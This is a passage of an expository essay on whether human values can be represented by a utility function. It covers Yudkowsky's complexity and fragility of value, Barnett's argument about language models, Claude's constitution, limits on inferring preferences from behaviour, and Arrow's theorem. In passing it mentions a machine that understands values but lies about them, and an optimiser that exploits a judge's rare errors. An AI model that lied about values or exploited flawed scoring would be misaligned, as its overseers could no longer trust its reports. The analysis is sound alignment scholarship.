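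This measures how many judgments someone has to make, which is what interests Mandler, but it doesn't measure information. Every tie-free ranking of the million outcomes needs exactly 20 criteria, whether it comes from 20 weights or has no pattern at all. In a patternless ranking, each criterion is an arbitrary division of the outcomes into two groups. Recording one takes about a million bits, so all 20 take about 20 million, roughly as many as the ranking itself. Criteria save space only when they can be stated briefly, as Nadia's can.

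### Short formulas and what they assume

The best-known way to keep a utility function short is to give each feature of an outcome points and add them up. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) explains when this is legitimate for someone who maximises expected utility. Her preferences between lotteries must depend only on the chance of each feature taken separately, not on which features occur together, a condition called additive independence.

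Suppose Nadia cares about her health and about evenings with her family. One lottery gives her an even chance of having both or neither. Another gives her an even chance of having only her health or only the evenings. Both lotteries give her a 50% chance of each, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between them.

But she may enjoy the evenings much more when she is well. Suppose having neither is worth 0, either one alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 4. The first lottery then has an expected utility of 2 and the second has 1, so she prefers the first. No sum of separate scores can represent this preference. Giving each feature one point would still rank the four certain outcomes correctly, so separate scores fail only when she faces risks.

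We can repair the formula by adding a bonus of 2 points for having both. Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition than additive independence that allows a multiplicative formula, which is nearly as short as a sum. If interactions are numerous and irregular, however, the repairs add up. For 20 yes-or-no features:

| Formula | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| A weight for each feature | 20 |
| Also a bonus or penalty for each pair | 210 |
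| Also one for each group of three | 1,350 |
| One for every possible group | 1,048,575 |

The last formula can represent any utility function on these outcomes, but it is as long as a list of every outcome's utility.

Conditional preference networks, developed by Craig Boutilier and other computer scientists, handle interactions differently. For each feature, the network records which other features affect the person's preference about it, and what she prefers in each case if everything else stays the same. Nadia's preferences about honesty and promotion take three lines: she prefers honesty to lying; if she was honest, she prefers to be promoted; if she lied, she prefers not to be. These lines determine her ranking of all four outcomes, which no fixed number of points for a promotion could represent.

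If no feature depends on more than two others, and the dependencies don't run in a circle, 20 features need fewer than 80 lines. But the network usually leaves out some trade-offs. If Nadia would prefer a promotion, all else being equal, and would also prefer more evenings at home, all else being equal, the network doesn't specify whether the promotion is worth losing the evenings. A utility function has to include that trade-off, so the network is shorter partly because it contains less information.

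All these formulas also omit the information needed to recognize the features, so 20 weights are enough only for someone who already knows what the 20 features mean. "Was she honest?" counts as one yes-or-no feature, but a program given only a recording of Nadia's interview would need some way to tell honesty from evasion, tact and an innocent mistake.

### What Yudkowsky means by complexity of value

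People who believe in the complexity of value think that both the list of features and their definitions are long. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky says that an AI that had to do the right thing "without further looking at humans" would need preferences containing a large amount of information, which he describes as complexity in Kolmogorov's sense. Estimating how much information a utility function for human values would contain presupposes that there could be one, so the thesis doesn't count against utility functions.

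The qualification about looking at humans is essential because Yudkowsky's thesis concerns the length of the shortest program that has no access to people. Kolmogorov complexity also has a conditional version, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object when given some other data. Yudkowsky does not deny that, with access to people, "Find out what they want, and ask when in doubt" may be a much shorter instruction. A reply in the comments on Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the same article, explains that the thesis excludes such indirect solutions, including an AI that detects ambiguities in what it has learned about human values and asks about them.

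Yudkowsky's evidence begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues against reducing some of these to others, for example by treating freedom as only a means to happiness. He grants that a little more freedom often makes people happier, but says that a powerful machine that maximized only happiness would find more effective means, and might fill the world with brains fixed at maximum happiness. If that seems a terrible outcome, then freedom is not merely a means to happiness.

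Even a single item on the list can be hard to define. Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some corrections, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human living in a simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

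He contrasts this with learning facts. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet people later used the same brains to discover general relativity. They could do so because a few principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence, apply everywhere. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in many familiar situations may still go wrong in an unfamiliar one.

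Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail because most 1,000-byte strings can't be described much more briefly. This argument is weak because it applies to strings chosen at random, whereas human values come from highly structured brains and cultures. Past failures are better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to compressing sensory information, but both left out much of Frankena's list.

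Taken literally, the claim about Kolmogorov complexity could even be false. Yudkowsky considers a very short program that simulates evolution repeatedly, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity, and then reads off that species' values. Such a program would be useless in practice and monstrous if it worked, so he restricts the thesis to feasible and acceptable ways of building an AI. This restriction makes the thesis more relevant to engineers, but it also makes it partly a claim about what engineers can do, as well as about the information in human values.

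One commenter on the Arbital page doubts that complexity is the main issue. The commenter argues that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one precise specification of that goal. Being unsure how to specify a simple goal can be as good a reason for caution as knowing that a goal is complicated.

### A thousand desires

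In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection produced complex human values even though it selects by a single criterion, the spread of an organism's genes. An animal that cared only about spreading its genes would need to know which foods, mates and alliances served that end, and no brain could work this out. Evolution instead produced brains that valued things such as sugar, sex, status, curiosity and love of one's children for their own sake, because these had tended to go along with having descendants.

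When humans became able to plan, they used planning to pursue the desires they already had. That is why people use contraception and enjoy recordings of Bach. Yudkowsky writes that evolution's one goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

This is a good explanation of why people want many unrelated things, but people don't value everything they want. Someone who eats too much sugar may regard the craving as a nuisance, and a utility function for her values could leave it out. If people would disown most of their desires after thinking about them long enough, their remaining values could be fairly simple. Love of one's children seems unlikely to disappear this way, but boredom might, at least for some people. We can't tell from evolutionary history how many of their desires each person would keep.

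Philosophers who think moral truths don't depend on human psychology have another reason for doubt, because on their view the history of human desires is little evidence of how complicated morality is. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post by Wei Dai, pointed out that in a survey of philosophers 56.3% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 27.7% anti-realism. Among specialists in the field the gap was narrower, 42.5% to 38.2%. Realism doesn't imply that morality is simple, though. Even a utilitarian who thinks only pleasure matters has to define pleasure and decide how to count it in creatures very different from humans.

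### What happens if one value is missing

A long specification would be less of a worry if small omissions did little damage. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that some omissions would ruin everything, and gives three examples of minds that lack a single human value:

- A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time.
- A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not whether the feeling was accurate, might create the feelings without any real discoveries or lovers.
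- A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.)

He doesn't claim every omission would be this bad. Elsewhere he says a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may produce 0% of the value rather than 95%.

Whether this is right depends more on how the parts of the utility function combine than on its length. Suppose there are 20 equally important values, each scored from 0 to 1. If utility is their sum, a machine that ignores one value and maximises the rest still achieves at least 95% of the maximum, provided the values don't compete. If utility is their product and the ignored value falls to zero, utility is zero however well the machine does on the other 19. Yudkowsky's examples are plausible because the values in them combine like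 a product. A discovery that nobody experiences is worth little, and so is a feeling of discovery when nothing has been discovered. A sum can also be fragile if one of its terms can become very negative, as the term for suffering can.

In a post, Wei Dai agrees that human values are complex but doubts that a good future must be complex too. Dai's example is an alien that has all human values plus a desire to fill the universe with pleasure, which matters to it far more than anything else. While it lacks the power to do this, it behaves much like a human. If it gained that power, it would create a very simple universe, even though its values are more complex than ours.

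Humans may be a little like this alien, because many of their desires are easy to satisfy. Suppose friendship can contribute at most 100 to someone's utility, while another value contributes 1 for every unit of resources she has. With ten units of resources, friendship is far more important. With a million units, a machine that ignored friendship would lose only about 0.01% of the total utility. Dai suggests that specifying the few values whose contributions keep growing with resources might therefore capture nearly all of the utility, and that people might be able to write that specification by hand.

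Dai notes that this works only if values add together. If friendship instead multiplies the worth of everything else, leaving it out is a disaster no matter how many resources are available. *Value is Fragile* gives reasons to think some values interact this way, so Dai's shortcut looks risky. But a handful of examples can't show how common such interactions are, and neither Yudkowsky nor Dai has measured this.

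### Can a language model be the utility function?

For years, nobody could write the functions these arguments were about. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that language models were close to providing one. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model and get a judgment of how good it was that was about as reliable as an average person's.

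Barnett was criticising Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. They had long said that specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones was hard. In an essay that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, without specifying that she should be safe and unharmed. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe all the judgments a person would make, but that the message might not be short. Barnett took this to mean that the task was to capture ordinary human judgments, and thought that GPT-4 had made good progress on it.

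Barnett claimed that people now had something they could consult about human values. This requires more than a machine that understands values, since such a machine could still lie about them or refuse to answer. He did not say that MIRI had expected machines to find human values impossible to understand, or that GPT-4 cared about those values. On Barnett's view, the complexity of value shows that machines have to learn values rather than have them written in by hand, but it shows little about how hard it is to make AI safe.

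In reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought a superintelligent machine would have trouble predicting human judgments. The complexity of human values mattered to him because it makes it harder to give a machine the right preferences, and a machine can predict what people value without preferring it.

A commenter restated Barnett's argument in terms of length, saying that a specification of roughly human values could now be as short as an instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders of Barnett objected that a person on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context of each decision, while a language model could be part of the machine that makes the decisions.

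Both instructions are short only because something else holds the information. "Ask GPT-4" is a few words long, but following it requires GPT-4, which is a very large file. In terms of conditional complexity, human values may take few bits to specify given a good language model and very many without one. Barnett's claim is therefore compatible with the complexity of value as Yudkowsky defines it, since training on human writing gives a model a great deal of information about humans.

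Another commenter argued that the question is whether human values are easier to single out than other goals that would lead to the same behaviour in training, and that even the conditional length doesn't measure this. A machine with a better model of the world can single out anything in it with fewer bits, including goals that nobody wants the machine to have. A better language model could therefore shorten the description of every goal without changing which is shortest.

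An average person's reliability in judging outcomes may be enough for giving advice but far from enough for a utility function that a powerful machine maximises. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a superb score to one outcome in a million. Someone who asks it about a few dozen plans will probably never notice. A machine that searches a billion outcomes for the highest score will come across about a thousand of these mistakes, and is likely to choose one of them. In a related comment, Vojta Kovarik accepted that language models already care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would survive much stronger pressure to optimise.

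The judge may also have to score outcomes that human judgments don't cover. Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human could have imagined and that fit human concepts badly. He points out that nobody can give a direct example, because any option a person could think of wouldn't qualify. A model that learned from human judgments would have to extend them to these cases. If people would have no settled view about an option even after hearing it described, it may have no correct score.

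Barnett was right about one part of the problem, writing values down. People no longer need to define honesty or friendship in code for a machine to recognise ordinary examples of them. This much weakens the objection that human values are too complicated to specify. But it doesn't show that the machine's judgments form a complete and transitive ranking, or that the machine will act on them.

### Written values in 2026

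AI developers now rely on this ability to understand ordinary language. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank the model's responses. Most of the document sets out principles and the reasons for them, but it also contains some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

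A utility function could include a prohibition of this kind, which resembles Omar's right when that right was simply respected or violated. The principles, however, leave the model to judge how they apply and how to weigh them against one another, so two readers could agree with every sentence and still rank some outcomes differently.

Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that language models process. At about four characters per token and eight bits per character, that is a little over a million bits, far fewer than are needed to specify a typical ranking of outcomes with 20 yes-or-no features. The constitution can be this short because Claude has already learned from other text what words like "honest" and "harm" mean.

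Before Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document describing its values, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used this document in training. A model that can repeat the text may still not follow it. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the published version, calls the constitution a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

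## Can the function be found from what people choose and say?

A program could try to learn Nadia's values from what she does, instead of relying on someone to write them down. Given enough of her choices, it can search for numbers that match them, then use those numbers to predict her next choice. Economists study shoppers this way, and AI companies train chatbots on people's choices between answers. But numbers can predict Nadia's choices well without measuring anything she values.

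### Choosing as if

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences can be represented numerically if they meet certain conditions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems can't establish what a person wants. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never gets tired, but it isn't one. Similarly, a theorem may show that we can represent Nadia as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't follow that the utilities describe her desires.

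They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and prefers to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Adler in danger, yet he still protects her. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before because it derives them only from his preferences.

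A more ordinary example is someone who would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though she would save $10 either way. We could explain this by giving her extra utility for the feeling of getting a bargain. But if we count every habit and impulse as part of her utility, we can no longer use it to distinguish what she wants from what gets in the way of her pursuing it.

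Meacham and Weisberg present a dilemma for anyone who equates the theorem's utilities with desires. If this is a claim about psychology, it needs evidence, and experiments like Allais's count against it. If "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns, no experiment can refute the claim, but people who violate the axioms then have no utilities, and we need another reason to care about utility.

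The philosopher David Christensen defends the theorems by replacing the psychological claim with the rule that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer to stake a prize on B. A mismatch between someone's beliefs and preferences is then irrational rather than impossible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the rule doesn't determine how confident a person is, because any other numbers in the same order also satisfy it. Lyle Zynda accepts this and holds that only the features that all the matching representations share are real. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then never say that someone thinks B *much* more likely than A, even though that belief may explain why she bets on B without hesitating.

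Utilities raise a similar problem. Suppose Nadia ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes. We could instead score the outcomes 1, 2 and 4 and rank lotteries by the geometric mean, which multiplies scores where an ordinary average adds them. An even chance of the best and worst outcomes ties with the middle outcome under both methods, since the average of 0 and 2 is 1 and the geometric mean of 1 and 4 is √(1 × 4) = 2. The two methods rank all lotteries over these outcomes the same way, but the step from the middle outcome to the best is as large as the step from the worst to the middle on the first scale, and twice as large on the second.

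The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes utilities unique, up to a choice of zero and unit, only if we insist on taking ordinary averages. Other rules allow rival representations of the same preferences. *Realism and representations in decision theory* asks when such representations describe different psychological states and when they are two notations for the same one. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the probabilities in representation theorems aren't shown to be a person's real degrees of belief, and looks for a foundation for decision theory that doesn't use those theorems.

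A defender of utility functions could reply that "as if" is good enough, because a program that serves Nadia has to do what she would prefer, and it can use either scale for this. I think this is a good reply as long as her choices reflect her values. Meacham and Weisberg describe a case where they don't, in which a man wants above all to drink the fine whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. His choices may perfectly fit the utility function of someone who disapproves of drink. A program that learned this function would keep pouring his whisky away.

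### Telling values from mistakes

Suppose Nadia sets an alarm every night to go running, but switches it off every morning and goes back to sleep. She may value her health but give in to temptation, or she may care more about sleep than she admits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove that such questions can't be answered from behaviour alone.

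They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and weaknesses. An explanation fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly what she does. Here are five that fit Nadia:

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
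|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Health, and some sleep | Plans well at night, gives in to temptation in the morning |
| Perfectly rational | Doing exactly what she does | Always takes the best action |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Doing anything else | Always takes the worst action |
| Empty | Nothing | Would act this way whatever she valued |
| Sensible, reversed | Illness and exhaustion | Aims for the opposite of what she values, with the same lapses |

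More observations wouldn't help. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and all five explanations still fit her behavior. Any reward function fits if we pair it with a planner that ignores it and simply produces the behavior we observed. If a program accepted the last of the five explanations and tried to give her what she valued, it would try to make her ill.

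Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (shortest program length) and argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function takes only a little code. Any program for an explanation that fits is therefore nearly a program for Nadia's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour.
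2. Conversely, a program for her behaviour needs only a little more code to produce the rational, anti-rational or empty explanation. For the rational one, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that picks the highest reward.
3. These three explanations are therefore always about as short as any explanation can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner turns the sensible explanation into its reverse. The two are about equally long, so simplicity can't distinguish what she values from the opposite.

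The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the three in step 3, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment, for example, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how much this effect had distorted each of her choices.

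This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible explanation contains more information than a record of behaviour, but it may still be the shortest way to produce that record. The laws of motion are much shorter than a list of every position the planets have had, even though they also imply where the planets would have gone from other starting points. If Nadia's brain contains something like goals and habits, the shortest program that produces her behaviour could include them. Occam's razor would then favour the sensible explanation over the first three alternatives, though perhaps only by a few lines of code. It would still give almost no reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its reverse.

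### Adding assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility of learning someone's values. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree with each other, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and think a program needs them too.

Many programs assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but make random mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is its utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses. This excludes the anti-rational explanation, but it works badly for Nadia's alarm. If she chooses sleep on 95% of mornings and β is 1, the program assigns sleep the higher utility by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. It cannot represent a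 mistake that she makes nearly every day.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming resource rationality instead, the view that many apparent mistakes come from a sensible use of limited time and brainpower. People act from habit, for instance, because planning everything afresh would take too much effort. A program that made this assumption would give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, so Nadia's choice when she sets the alarm would count more than her choice when she is half asleep.

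Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered a version of this idea, in which human biases were the best use of limited thinking in our ancestors' environments. They objected that it would be extremely difficult to apply and that it wrongly assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The objection is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, which concerns the limits on a person's thinking rather than her ancestors' environment. Assuming that people try to achieve what they value also seems safe enough, and it rules out the absurd explanations. But it may not settle whether Nadia should get up, since she could also be too optimistic at night, when the cold morning is still hours away.

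Armstrong later proposed looking for preferences in people's thoughts rather than their behaviour. The plan starts from "partial preferences", which people have when they imagine two situations that differ in one respect and judge one to be better. For example, someone might think that she would rather not walk down an alley in case she gets mugged. The plan has roughly four steps:

1. Ask her short hypothetical questions to find out her partial preferences and how strong they are, while trying not to create new ones.
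2. Group similar preferences together and extend them to situations she has never considered.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up, giving stronger preferences more weight.
4. Adjust the weights according to her preferences about her own preferences. If Nadia wishes she cared less about staying in bed, this reduces the weight of her desire to sleep.

The result is a utility function. Armstrong doesn't claim that people already have one, but prefers this format because a self-modifying machine is more likely to keep a utility function unchanged, and because utility functions are easy to transfer to new situations. Treating partial preferences as the ones that count is a normative assumption.

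Extending the preferences is probably the hardest step. Someone who cares about happy experiences may not know which animals or machines can have them, but a program couldn't compare every possible future without an answer. The steps also leave many decisions to the designer, so two careful designers could produce different functions for the same person. Armstrong hopes that any reasonable version will avoid disasters. If so, the function could be useful, but the designers would have constructed part of it rather than found it in the person.

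### How much better?

Even a choice made without error may not show how much the person cares. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method of training chatbots can always select the best available model if people report only which of two answers is better.

In their example, model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B has a better style on two other questions. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if correcting the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, model A is far better.

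The usual training methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which, like noisy rationality, infers how much better an answer is from how often people choose it. The model would treat fixing an obvious spelling mistake as no less important than removing harmful medical advice, because nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases. In practice, most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so there is no frequency to observe.

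Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to improve one answer to the level of another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the payments predicted payments for new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some advantage was expected, since only the first model was trained on payments, but the result shows that the amounts were more than noise. Models trained on the payments also did better on tests such as Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chatbots. But nobody had to pay, so the judgments may not show what people would really give up.

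The proof covers only comparisons between answers to the same question, so it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that alignment *needs* cardinal feedback. Nadia's choices between lotteries were also comparisons, and they were enough to measure her utilities. People could similarly choose between correcting the medical error and improving both of the other answers. With enough such comparisons, a program could learn how to trade one question off against another without asking anyone for a number.

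### Conflict, reasons and honesty

A person may also disagree with her own choices. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) objects that the standard concept of preference treats people as black boxes that take in a situation and output a decision. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In a task for young children, a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule, so their choices would suggest that they prefer fewer treats.

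Sotala adds that wanting and liking depend on separate brain processes, and that researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. He suspects that what people like matters more to their values than what they merely crave, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

A utility function can still represent the addict's values. Outcomes can include his desires, so he could rank being free of the craving above satisfying it. But this ranking is hard to learn from choices that go against it. Asking him would help, since he can say that he wishes he didn't want the drug. However, what people say isn't decisive either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

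Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. They call "preference" a thin concept, since it conveys only that one thing is better than another. Honesty, beauty and health are thick concepts, which both describe something and evaluate it.

This difference matters when a program handles a new case. Nadia ranks getting promoted by telling the panel about her failed project above getting promoted by hiding it. Suppose the panel asks only about her successes, and she answers truthfully without mentioning the failure. Her ranking of the original four outcomes doesn't show where this one belongs. To place it, the program would have to work out what the panel would assume from her silence, whether she meant to mislead them, and whether she considers the omission dishonest.

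Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of aeroplanes, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A program that had recorded only a preference for unlimited ownership would have grounded the planes. If it had also recorded why people cared about owning the air, it could have inferred that the new rule would do landowners little harm.

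Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decisions. A person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as honesty and health. She then combines these judgments into a ranking as far as she can, which may leave gaps. Finally, she uses the ranking to choose. A utility function could summarise the second stage if the ranking had no gaps, but it would omit the reasons for the ranking, and a program needs those reasons to extend the ranking.

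This is a more plausible account of how people think than a list of preferences, but it makes learning harder. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour can't separate two hidden parts of a model, and this model has more than two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's concepts. They suggest that language models could supply the approximate meanings of words like "honest", as part of a more structured model of human thinking.

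### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models are useful for testing what a good fit proves, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and then check whether the fitted utilities predict anything else. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a coffee mug to physicists discovering a new particle. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and averaged the results.

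They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is the mean utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

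For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices left out of the fitting, but for a program that answered at random, they predicted only 50.3%. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

The results show that the models' choices are close to a ranking. They can't show that the models rank every pair of outcomes, because the models had to pick one of the two. They also don't settle whether the ranking affects anything else a model does. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest utility. But these questions still required the models to choose between outcomes.

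In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas: countries, religions, animal species and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking.

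If the utilities measured something like desire, the models might have worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly. A panel of three language models compared the models' work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

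The models could have done better, and the judges could have told the difference. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, quality improved in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than promising nothing. The models therefore responded to some consequences, but not in proportion to their fitted utilities.

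These results show that a function can predict one kind of choice very accurately and still fail to predict behaviour we would expect it to influence. They don't prove that the models have no values. A conscientious human translator might care more about one charity than another, yet translate equally well for both.

The sizes of the fitted utilities may be less reliable than their order. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable. However, moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

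### An order that appears only on average

Researchers often average a model's answers before fitting a function to them, and the average can have a ranking that the separate answers lack. Suppose a model compares A, B and C, and its choices depend on which option the question mentions first:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
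| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

With the original order, the model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. With the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. But on average it prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, so a utility function fits the averages.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real models. The researchers asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different value, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others. The stories had six levels of severity, and they presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

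They used the two tests from the dispute over Tversky's gambles. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but only 13 sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, xAI's Grok treated physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

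When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. They also ranked the violations very similarly, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least serious, as most people had in an earlier experiment. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

If a model merely tends to pick whichever option comes first, averaging the two orders cancels this bias and may reveal a real preference, which is why Mazeika and colleagues did it. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and used only the first word of each response, so the models might be more consistent if they could think before answering. But someone who asks a model for moral advice puts the question in only one order, so the average may not describe the answer she gets.

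A function fitted to a person's choices can be misleading in the same way. If Nadia puts her career first all week and her family first every weekend, her average choices may look like those of someone who always tries to balance the two. A program that acted on the average would offer her compromises she would turn down on any day.

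## Can one utility function stand for the values of many people?

"Human values" often means the values of a family, a country or all of humanity, and a group may have no utility function even if every member has one. Majority voting can turn three transitive rankings into Condorcet's cycle. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) describes a team in which the most senior executive decides unless she is indifferent, in which case the decision passes to the next executive. If the first executive cares only about liberty and the second only about welfare, the team ranks outcomes as Omar did, so it has no utility function even though each executive has one.

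### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining people's rankings avoids such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that the rule should meet:

- Any preferences: the rule works whatever complete and transitive rankings the members have.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
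- Unanimity: if every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- No dictator: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- Independence: how the group ranks A and B depends on how each member ranks A against B, and not on where they put other options.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when a group has three or more options. Majority voting fails Ordering, and the executives' rule makes the most senior executive a dictator.

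The theorem no longer applies if we drop the first condition and assume that the group's members have similar enough preferences. Suppose three sisters are deciding how much to spend on repairing a house. Each has a favourite amount, and likes other amounts less the further they are above or below it. Majority voting among an odd number of people with preferences like these always gives a complete and transitive ranking, with the middle favourite amount at the top.

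Relaxing Ordering helps less. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its indifference need not be, the other conditions allow only dictatorships and oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group prefers A to B whenever all the oligarchs do, and any one of them can veto a group preference.

If the sisters give up Independence, they can award points. Suppose they can sell the house, rent it out, keep it or turn it into flats, and each gives four points to her first choice, three to her second, and so on. The eldest ranks selling first and renting second, while the other two rank renting first and selling second. Renting wins by 11 points to 10. If the eldest moves renting to the bottom of her list, it gets only 9 points and selling wins, although no sister has changed her mind about selling versus renting. The eldest might therefore misreport her ranking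 to make selling win. Jean-Charles de Borda, who gave the method its name, reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

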